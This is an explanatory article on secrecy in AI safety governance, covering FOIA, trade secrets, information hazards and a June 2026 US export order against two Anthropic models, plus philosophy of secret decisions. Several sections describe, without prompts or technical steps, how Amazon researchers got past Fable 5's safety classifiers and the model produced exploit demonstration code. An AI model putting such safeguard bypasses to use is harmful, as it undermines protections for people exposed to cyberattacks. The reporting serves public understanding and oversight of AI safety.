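# Secrecy in AI safety governance: trade secrets, hazardous information and evidence that cannot be challenged

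## Who holds the evidence about dangerous AI systems, and why it is kept secret

Secrecy in AI safety governance means withholding the evidence that companies and governments use to decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to release or keep running. The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which are trained by a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Decisions about these models also affect many people outside those companies, including businesses that run their products on the models and may be attacked by people using them. Few of the people affected ever see the evidence.

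In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. In June the US government made an emergency decision against two Anthropic models. Such a decision restricts a model or its developer immediately, before the usual notice, hearing or rulemaking. Also in June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified process to measure what models can do in cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies and officials give three reasons for keeping such evidence from outsiders: commercial confidentiality, the danger that details would help attackers, and national security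 classification.

### What the evidence is and who has it

The most familiar evidence comes from capability tests, in which an evaluator gives the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and records how far it gets. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take humans 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. But the practice networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system. Someone who learned only the success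 rate, without these test conditions, could not judge how much it shows.

Developers run the same kind of tests and also hold much other evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the same model, covers deployment and usage patterns and the monitoring of training. Only the developer can gather most of this evidence, because it trains the model and usually controls access to it. The same is true of many incident logs, which record what a model did, and on whose instructions, when something went wrong.

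Reports of bypassed safeguards often come from outside the developer. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch what the training misses, but customers, academics and rivals occasionally find ways around both. The developer learns the details only if the finder shares them. Intelligence agencies hold the evidence about adversaries, for example that a foreign state plans to use a model against a power grid, and outsiders can rarely repeat the work that produced it.

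Outside evaluators and government institutes depend on others for access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported in September 2026 that the UK institute had no pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. It also cited a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with the institute until US authorities had tested them.

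The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, has access to unreleased models but no longer publishes its findings. On May 5, 2026, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week. In June, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments, though its internal testing continued, according to unnamed people in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing. In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),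 found that the center, by then renamed, had stopped publishing its research.

### Three grounds for withholding

Three questions tell the grounds apart: whom disclosure would harm, how long the harm would last, and who decides that the material stays secret.

A **trade secret** is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For an AI developer, this can include a model's design, how its training data was put together or how its filters work. Disclosure harms the owner and helps its competitors for as long as the information gives an advantage. Some details may not give one for long, because new models arrive every few months. The owner first decides to keep the material secret, and an agency or a court may later have to rule on the claim.

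An **information hazard** is a risk of harm from spreading true information. The likely victims are third parties. Publishing a description of an unrepaired flaw in an operating system endangers everyone who runs that system, while the company that wrote the description may not be harmed. The danger usually ends once the maintainers have repaired the flaw and users have installed the repair, because an attacker then gains little from reading about it. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous stays hazardous indefinitely. No general rule settles who decides what to do with hazardous information, so the decision tends to fall to whoever holds it, whether a researcher, a company or an official.

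**Classified information** is information that a government restricts to people with security clearances because it expects disclosure to damage national security. An archived guide titled *FOIA Exemptions* lists what US officials may classify under a 2009 executive order, including military plans, foreign government information, and intelligence sources and methods. The harm from disclosure can last for decades, since exposing a source may endanger that person long after the intelligence is outdated. Executive officials decide what to classify, under criteria that the president sets.

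The same document can be kept secret for commercial, public safety and national security reasons. Instructions that lead a model to attack a server may be commercially valuable to the firm that wrote them, useful to criminals, and classified if an intelligence agency uses them as a test. Considering each reason separately helps to show which one explains the secrecy. If the software's maintainers have repaired a flaw and a company still refuses to describe it, danger to the public is no longer a good explanation.

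Some refusals rest on none of these three reasons. When journalists asked about the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release, the White House argued that parts of it were classified. But a spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* added that the government had no duty to broadcast information merely because it was unclassified.

### Secret from whom

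A holder of evidence can show a document to one reader and keep it from another, and readers need it for different purposes. A legislature wants to know whether an agency uses its powers well. A court has to judge whether a particular decision was lawful. The party bound by the decision, chiefly the developer when the order is against a model, needs to see enough of the grounds to contest them in front of someone who can change the decision. The public has a general claim to know what officials do in its name. A rival company has the weakest claim and would gain the most from seeing a trade secret.

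Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said that only companies taking part in the White House's pre-release framework would receive its details. Competing developers in the framework could therefore read the rules, while researchers and US allies could not. According to TechRadar, Congress did not know the details either. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), an opinion article, suggests that some people inside the participating companies may also be shut out, because a developer's own engineers may lack the clearance to learn how the government measured their model.

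### Deep and shallow secrets

Nobody can demand a document without some idea that it exists. In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele used this point to distinguish deep secrets, whose existence outsiders do not suspect, from shallow secrets, which outsiders know someone is keeping from them. An employee who hears that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance can ask what happened there, but she will not think to ask about a meeting she never heard of.

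*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applies the idea to governments and treats it as a matter of degree. The depth of a state secret depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. Pozen gives the example of an imaginary CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. If only intelligence officers know, they all have much the same training and duties. Adding a few Justice Department lawyers hardly enlarges the group, but their first job is to enforce the law, so they may object or take the matter to other officials. Timing also matters, because a public that learns of the plot just after the killing can no longer influence it.

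How deep a secret is also depends on how one describes it, a difficulty Pozen admits he cannot fully resolve. Americans in the Second World War knew that their government was developing weapons, but hardly any of them could have guessed at an atomic bomb. Similarly, the public knows that US agencies test AI models for cyber capabilities, but a particular failed test could remain a deep secret.

Pozen concludes that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones. But shallow secrets can also conceal illegal government conduct, as Condon later pointed out in the *Washington University Law Review*. The National Security Archive (2010), a group that campaigns for open records, called Pozen's conclusion "very troubling" because it accepts such a wide range of secrecy between full exposure and total concealment.

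### The Freedom of Information Act

The usual way to challenge a shallow secret in the United States is a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Anyone may request a federal agency's records and may sue if the agency refuses. The law has nine exemptions and three exclusions, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *FOIA Exemptions and Exclusions*. An agency must name the exemption it relies on. If an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency must redact that part and release the rest, according to a guide by the Digital Media Law Project. FOIA covers copies of a company's files that an agency holds, but not the company's own files.

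The exemptions cover the three grounds unevenly. Exemption 1 covers classified material, and the statutory text in *Nine Exemptions*, from the Treasury bureau TTB, requires that the material be "in fact properly classified", so a judge can check whether the classification was proper. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. No exemption covers hazardous information as such. An agency that fears a release would help attackers has to classify the material, find another statute that forbids its release, or fit it under an exemption that Congress wrote for some other purpose.

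A requester can learn something even from an agency that releases nothing, as a current case shows. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text of the pre-release framework (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026), and on September 1 it sued (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government replied on October 30 with a Vaughn index, which describes each record an agency is withholding under FOIA and the exemption claimed for it. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, and the government is withholding every page. One record is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claims Exemptions 1 and 3 for it, and also Exemption 5, which protects privileged communications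 within the government. The framework is still secret, but the secret is a very shallow one, because its opponents know the document's title, date and length, and which exemptions they have to defeat.

An agency can reveal even less by refusing to say whether any records exist. The FBI responded this way to a 2023 request about payments to social media companies, according to *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI's Stonewalling over Payments* (2026), a press release from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which is a litigant.

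### One test report, sorted

Suppose a government institute tests a new model after receiving a tip and reports that it can find serious flaws in widely used software. No single reason for secrecy applies to the whole report.

| Part of the report | Likely ground for withholding | What ends the harm | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Usually none | Not applicable | Everyone |
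| Test method | None for an outline; classification or information hazard for the exact tasks | Retirement of the test | Outline: everyone. Full version: the developer, a court, cleared legislators |
| Prompts given to the model | Information hazard | Changes that make the prompts useless | The developer, other evaluators, a court |
| Flaws found | Information hazard | Repair of the software | Its maintainers at once; everyone after the repair |
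| Model internals | Trade secret | Loss of commercial value | The developer; evaluators and a court under a duty of confidence; no rivals |
| Source of the tip | Classification, if the tip came from intelligence | Possibly nothing | Cleared officials, a judge in private |

The AI Security Institute's report on Mythos Preview gives the public roughly what the first two rows would allow: scores, an outline of the method, and the limits of both. One argument for withholding more of the method is that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok, a critic of the executive order, accepts this argument.

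Anthropic has roughly followed the course in the table for the flaws its model found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls, which the company described publicly after the maintainers had repaired it. For many unrepaired flaws, it published only a commitment, a short cryptographic value that can later be used to prove that a document existed at the time and has not been changed since.

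The source of the tip is the hardest part to share. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv Surveillance Accountability Inc v ODNI* (2025) summarizes a September 2025 ruling in which the court treated the claims under Exemptions 1 and 3 as a single question of whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. A tip would not be an intelligence secret merely because it came from a competitor, and the developer would have good reason to want to know that its accuser sells a rival product.

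The three grounds for secrecy justify withholding very little in the table from the developer. The developer already has the internals, and it needs the prompts to repair its safeguards. That leaves only the source of the tip and perhaps the exact test. An official who has good reason to keep the report from the public still needs a separate reason to keep it from the company that must comply with the decision.

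### Control of the evidence

The official who controls the evidence for a decision often works for the body that made it. According to Hickok, Executive Order 14409 gives the director of the National Security Agency the final decision on whether a model crosses the threshold for government review, and the benchmark behind that decision is classified. A developer that disagrees would have to ask the government for the material to prove the decision wrong. In a FOIA suit, the agency that refused the request also writes the index of what it withheld. CAISI could once have published a second opinion, but two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people see an advantage in this arrangement because closeness to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

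A developer that declares its own model safe enough to release holds the usage records and training data, and has a large say in which outsiders test the model beforehand. Whether a company or an agency makes the decision, it often controls the evidence that anyone else would need to dispute that decision.

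## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreign national could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. On the evening of the order, it switched both off for all customers, including Americans. The department relaxed the order two weeks later and lifted it on June 30. The case involves all three grounds for secrecy. Amazon would not discuss what it had told officials, details of the weakness it reported might have helped attackers, and officials may also have relied on intelligence about a Chinese group.

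Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the two models as the same underlying system with different protections. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5's filters were classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look harmful. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well. Getting past a classifier therefore does not necessarily give a user anything dangerous, and much of the argument over the order is about what Amazon's researchers obtained when they did so.

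### The letter

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without describing it. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

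Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a license before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply. He did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

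Lutnick did cite two provisions of export law, which the law firm Mayer Brown identifies in a note to clients, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows it to tell a particular company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second power explains how Lutnick could bind one company by letter the same evening. Anthropic could work out from the citations what kind of danger officials had in mind, but not what had convinced them that it was real.

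Anthropic did have some evidence by that evening. It wrote that officials had told it verbally about one possible jailbreak, or way around Fable's safeguards, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order. It could therefore respond to what it supposed was the government's case, but it could not contest any other reason officials might have had.

The license requirement did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It cut off all users to make sure it complied.

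### Export control of a hosted model

Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning it runs on computers controlled by Anthropic or a cloud company. Users send it text and receive text back, but they never receive the weights, the numbers learned in training that they would need to run the model themselves. Export law mostly deals with transfers, such as shipping a machine or sending a file abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Under the interpretation behind Lutnick's order, Anthropic exported its model whenever it let a Canadian engineer use it, whether she was in Toronto or California.

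This was a new position for the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown points to three of the department's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on the department's website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. A January 2025 rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce had extended controls to model weights but not to models as such.

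A second legal difficulty was that the Export Control Reform Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any item for which the two models were necessary. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks what is being exported when a model answers a question: the weights, the act of computing the answer, or the capability itself. The control's reach depends on which of these counts as the export. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, a company might need to check its internal tools as well as its employees' accounts, because a program can automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

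A practical argument for the government's reading is that a spy who can question a model remotely gets much of the benefit of owning a copy while the access lasts, so a rule that covers only the weights leaves a large gap. That is a reason to give the department the power, but it does not show that Congress had done so. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control based on the technical features that worry it, so that every developer would know the threshold.

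### Why the government acted

Accounts from both sides agree on how the dispute began. Amazon's researchers wrote a report about getting around Fable's safeguards, Amazon told the administration, and officials took the matter up with Anthropic before they issued the order. On June 18, Fortune (2026) cited two sources familiar with Amazon who said the company had promptly told Anthropic as well. They said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on a June 11 call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that night and the next morning, but did not name them or report what they said.

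Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its part in the shutdown is harder to explain as an attack on a competitor. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

The severity of the weakness is still disputed. Mayer Brown, relying on public reporting, described a bypass that gave access to unrestricted capabilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30, it added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

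Anthropic also tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These results support the claim that Amazon had not reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. But Anthropic ran the tests itself. They also covered only the flaws in the report, so they do not show what the same technique would have achieved against harder targets.

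Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, denies that there was a bypass. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report, according to a June 15 story in Fortune (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested the models on code with publicly listed flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws, and that Fable did what defenders need a model to do. If her description is right, Amazon's tests provide little evidence about whether the models can find unknown flaws in real software, the ability that was the main reason for alarm about Mythos.

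Moussouris has relevant experience and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she appears to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so other outsiders could not check her interpretation. The security professionals who joined her in an open letter against the order had not read the report. Her position is also more favorable to Anthropic than the company's own, which accepts that Amazon bypassed a safeguard and calls the result a borderline case.

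Officials and their allies put more weight on how the company reacted. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Amodei had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem. Sacks made the allegation under his own name but was relaying what others had told him. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out "what I believe to be true".

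Other officials made similar charges anonymously. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. White House officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking the company to work with them, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cited on June 14. None of these accounts includes a record of the calls. A record showing that Anthropic was stubborn could help explain why officials gave up on a voluntary fix, but it would not prove that Fable was dangerous.

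On June 13, Albergotti reported a different explanation from a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House had learned of this. The article describes Mythos as a model launched in April, so the suspicion may have concerned the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass and the controls.

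The China explanation fits the law that Lutnick cited, which concerns foreign military intelligence. But he may have cited that law only because it let him act quickly against one company, so the explanation still depends on one unnamed person. If it is true, Anthropic spent its first days of talks answering the wrong accusation.

An even weaker report is News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026), which repeats another outlet's claim that a British government tester had spoken of "substantial progress" toward a universal bypass of Fable that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The article also says Anthropic restored Fable in mid-June, which Anthropic's own account contradicts. Even if the tester said this about the bypass, Anthropic's statement that nobody had yet found a universal one could still be true.

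Some observers wondered whether the order was politically motivated, because Anthropic was already suing the administration over a Pentagon blacklisting. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, expressed doubt about the motive, according to the law firm Steptoe. The public accounts do not establish whether politics played a part.

### How access returned

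Talks began soon after the shutdown. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Anthropic was arguing its case to the department that had issued the order and could withdraw it, but the company had lost both products before these talks began.

On June 26 Lutnick issued a second letter. According to Mayer Brown, he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He granted no exemption for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

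Before that, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, if Anthropic's figure is right, but at least partly right about the effect on defenders.

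Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, to report significant bypasses and misuse quickly, and to dedicate staff and computing power to joint research. Steptoe calls such promises conditions of Fable's return, while Anthropic presents them as commitments, some of which continued work it was already doing. Outsiders cannot tell which promises the government demanded unless they see the terms of the agreement.

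By July 1 the public knew a good deal about Anthropic's side of the case but much less about the government's. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Lutnick had confirmed the change. Lutnick's post, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. His statement describes the talks but gives no reason for the original order.

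Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, the department's own experts thought well of protections that the department had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's conclusion, and CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments.

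### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It argued, in a passage quoted by NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a software company could not recover the ground it lost during a suspension. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement.

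Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no existing export classification covered cloud access to a model. A court could have decided these questions without examining Amazon's report. Legion had more difficulty arguing that the order was disproportionate, because it had no access to the evidence. It instead cited an independent reviewer who called the government's response "way out of line", the same words Moussouris had used to Axios.

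Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. Restored access had met the company's immediate need, and the case ended without a judgment on whether the order was lawful. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in a comment reproduced by her firm, Spencer Fane, that the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had worried that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI, which remains possible without a judgment.

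### Was the order proportionate?

An order is proportionate if the danger it prevents justifies the damage it does and no milder measure would work as well. Hoefer describes two ways to assess a model's danger. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask what the model adds to the tools that attackers already have. Under a capability-based approach, officials can act on a dangerous ability even if other models have it too. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong defense under the first approach but nearly irrelevant under the second.

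The government may have used some of each approach. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, the particular flaws in Amazon's report mattered less than that someone had got past the safeguards on a Mythos-level model within days of its release. Somebody else might get further, and Anthropic expected that people would eventually find universal bypasses. Hoefer adds that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. But the argument would apply to any sufficiently capable model with imperfect safeguards, and Anthropic believes no developer can currently build perfect ones. Officials could have told Anthropic which approach they were using without revealing any secret.

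Several other facts would have helped to settle the matter, and most of them were safe to show to someone outside the government.

| Fact | Who held it | Who could have seen it without harm |
|---|---|---|
| What Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable | Amazon, Anthropic, officials | Anthropic already had the report; a court under seal; the public, a summary without the prompts |
| Whether weaker models could do the same | Anyone with the report and access to those models | Everyone, as a list of results |
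| Whether the bypass also worked for serious attacks | Whoever tested it further: Amazon, Anthropic or government testers | Anthropic and a court in full; the public, the conclusion after a fix |
| Whether anyone had used it in an attack | Anthropic, in its usage records; possibly intelligence agencies | A court in private; the public, a count of known cases |
| What the other companies told officials | Those companies and the officials | Anthropic and a court, in substance, without names if necessary |
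| Whether a China-linked group had access | Intelligence agencies, if the report is true | A judge in private; Anthropic, a summary that protects the source |
| What officials asked for on June 12 and how Anthropic replied | The people on the calls | Everyone, apart from any technical details |

Anthropic was unusually well placed to find out whether anyone had misused the bypass, because it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study such attempts and the model had been public for only three days. It could have searched its records for the behavior described in Amazon's report, and an official with access to the results could have judged whether the danger was immediate. In its first statement, Anthropic said only that nobody had disclosed to it a bypass that led to a harmful result, not that it had searched for one and found none.

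The order's scope is hard to explain by the bypass alone. A criminal in the United States could have used the same technique as a foreign spy, yet the license requirement applied only to foreigners. The requirement also covered Mythos 5, whose users had fewer safeguards to bypass. Suspected Chinese access would better explain both features. So would the simpler possibility that officials wanted the models offline and used the quickest legal power they had. Officials could have told Anthropic which explanation was right in a one-paragraph statement of reasons, even while withholding the supporting intelligence.

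Milder measures were possible. Anthropic could have suspended Fable alone while it trained a new classifier, and trusted partners could have kept Mythos 5 for defensive work, as some of them did after June 26. It is unclear whether officials offered anything like this on June 12, because accounts of the calls differ. Axios' sources said officials wanted the models taken down, while Sacks said Amodei refused to fix the bypass. Refusing to take the models down would have been more reasonable than refusing to fix the bypass. Notes of the calls, with the technical details removed, would help to settle which request Anthropic refused without helping an attacker.

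## When can a secret decision be justified to those it binds?

The June 12 letter stated what Anthropic had to do but not why. Political philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about whether officials can justify a decision to the people it binds while keeping the reasons secret. They were mostly thinking of wars, spies and rebellions, but an official who restricts an AI model on undisclosed evidence asks for the same kind of trust.

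### The dilemma of accountable secrecy

The problem can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who hold power over others must answer to them for how they use it.
2. Nobody can hold an official to account for a decision without knowing its grounds.
3. Some legitimate decisions fail if their grounds become known.
4. A society must therefore give up those decisions or accept weaker accountability for them.

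The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this dilemma in his 1999 article "Democratic Secrecy", which *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) summarizes. Thompson thought that citizens want both accountable officials and policies that work, so secrecy and democracy are not simply opposed. He wrote that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on "the very same democratic values" that count against it (quoted in Mokrosinska, 2018, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*).

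Democratic theorists usually base the first premise on consent. Thompson and Amy Gutmann write, in a book that Chinen cites, that someone who imposes her will on fellow citizens owes them reasons they can understand. That argument covers voters, but the June order also cut off foreign nationals, including the Canadian developers at Legion LegalTech, who had no vote in the United States. If officials owed these foreign nationals reasons, it was because the order limited what the foreign nationals could do.

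Authority is often thought to bind people whatever the content of a particular command, and *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* applies this idea to secret uses of power. A driver should stop at a red light without asking why it is red, and an order might likewise bind a company that does not know its grounds. But even if the company must obey for the time being, the official may have exceeded her powers, and the company needs to know the grounds to find out.

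The easiest defence of the second premise is that citizens normally control officials by voting, forming opinions and arguing in public, all of which require information. Sagar makes this point about information in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). The law professor Heidi Kitrosser likewise argues that voters need "multiple opportunities to discover information relevant to their votes", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reclaiming Accountability*.

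Sagar is especially worried about officials who defend a policy with evidence they refuse to show. Alberto Gonzales, attorney general under President George W. Bush, said that warrantless surveillance had been "extremely helpful in protecting America" but that he could not give examples because the program was classified. Citizens cannot simply dismiss such a claim. They let the government keep secrets because they accept that some information is too dangerous to publish, so it would be inconsistent to disbelieve every claim that rests on secret evidence.

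The political scientist Bruce Russett thought that citizens could still set the basic principles of policy without knowing the details. Sagar answers with an imaginary trade dispute over a natural resource. A citizen would accept a smaller share for the sake of peace, and would support using force only if negotiation would bring in almost nothing. She cannot apply this principle unless she knows how the negotiations are going. Someone who thinks the government should shut down an AI model only when the danger is immediate cannot apply that principle to the June order either, because the public does not know whether anyone had misused the bypass in Amazon's report.

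The third premise is true of some decisions. By 1940 American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, and if the government had published one to justify a policy, Japan could have changed the code. But officials can easily apply the premise too broadly. Chinen notes that governments also keep intelligence work secret because disclosure would embarrass them abroad. If a policy would fail only because voters who understood it would object, that is a reason to drop it.

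### The case for secrecy

The philosopher Sissela Bok gives three reasons why secrecy is useful to a society, which Chinen lists as deliberation, surprise and confidentiality. Secrecy helps deliberation because officials may not admit doubts or suggest unpopular options if they expect to read their words in a newspaper the next day. A government tester who is unsure whether a bypass is serious should be able to write that down. But critics of this argument, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, reply that the candor secrecy protects is often "candor that disserves the public interest". They accept some confidential deliberation and object only to presuming that all of it should be secret. The argument also justifies keeping discussion before a decision secret much better than it justifies withholding the reasons afterward.

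The need for speed or surprise is a reason to act before explaining. An official who had to debate her evidence publicly first might act too late, and a warning could prompt people to do what she wanted to prevent. But these reasons for silence mostly disappear once she has acted.

The need to protect sources can last much longer. A foreign state that discovers a spy can execute him or turn him into a double agent, and one that discovers a wiretap can send false messages over the line. Officials mainly stand to lose future information. Chinen accepts this argument but thinks it is stronger for some sources than others. A state can change a broken code, but it cannot easily hide a large troop movement from satellites, so images of the troops need less protection than the decoded messages. Secrecy also achieves little if the adversary already knows about the method, and a source is worth protecting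 only as far as its information matters to a decision.

A mistaken disclosure is also harder to correct than a mistaken refusal, because an official can release a withheld document later but cannot recall a published one. This is a good reason for caution with material such as working instructions for an attack. Chinen compares the argument to the precautionary principle, the idea that one should guard against a serious harm before there is proof of it, and warns that the principle is sometimes little help in making a decision. Secrecy can be dangerous too. Some historians believe that officials failed to share all the relevant Japanese messages with the commanders at Pearl Harbor, partly to protect the codebreaking, although others dispute this.

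### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such cases in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general rule on which someone acts, is "incompatible with publicity" (the translation used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity*, 2005). One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbor whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced this maxim, small states would unite against it and rival powers would intervene, so the plan could succeed only in secret. Kant took this as a sign that the plan was unjust.

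The test can show that a maxim is wrong, but not that it is right. Kant applied it to rules rather than to each action under them, so it leaves some room for secrets. The encyclopedia gives the example of agencies, such as the FBI, that have refused to say whether a record exists. An agency could openly announce that it will sometimes answer this way, and citizens could debate which reasons are permissible.

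The test nevertheless gives some strange results. Suppose the police plan to raid a mafia hideout on a certain day. If they announced the date, the criminals would leave, so a maxim that includes the date fails the test, though the raid is not unjust. A powerful despot's maxim of executing all rebels passes, because he can announce it and no one is strong enough to stop him.

The result of Kant's test also depends heavily on how the maxim is worded. "Raid the hideout on Tuesday" fails, while "keep the dates of raids secret" passes, and Kant gives no rule for choosing between them. Officials could make the June order pass by describing it as "Restrict a model at once when secret evidence shows a danger to national security," but that wording is general enough to fit almost any emergency decision.

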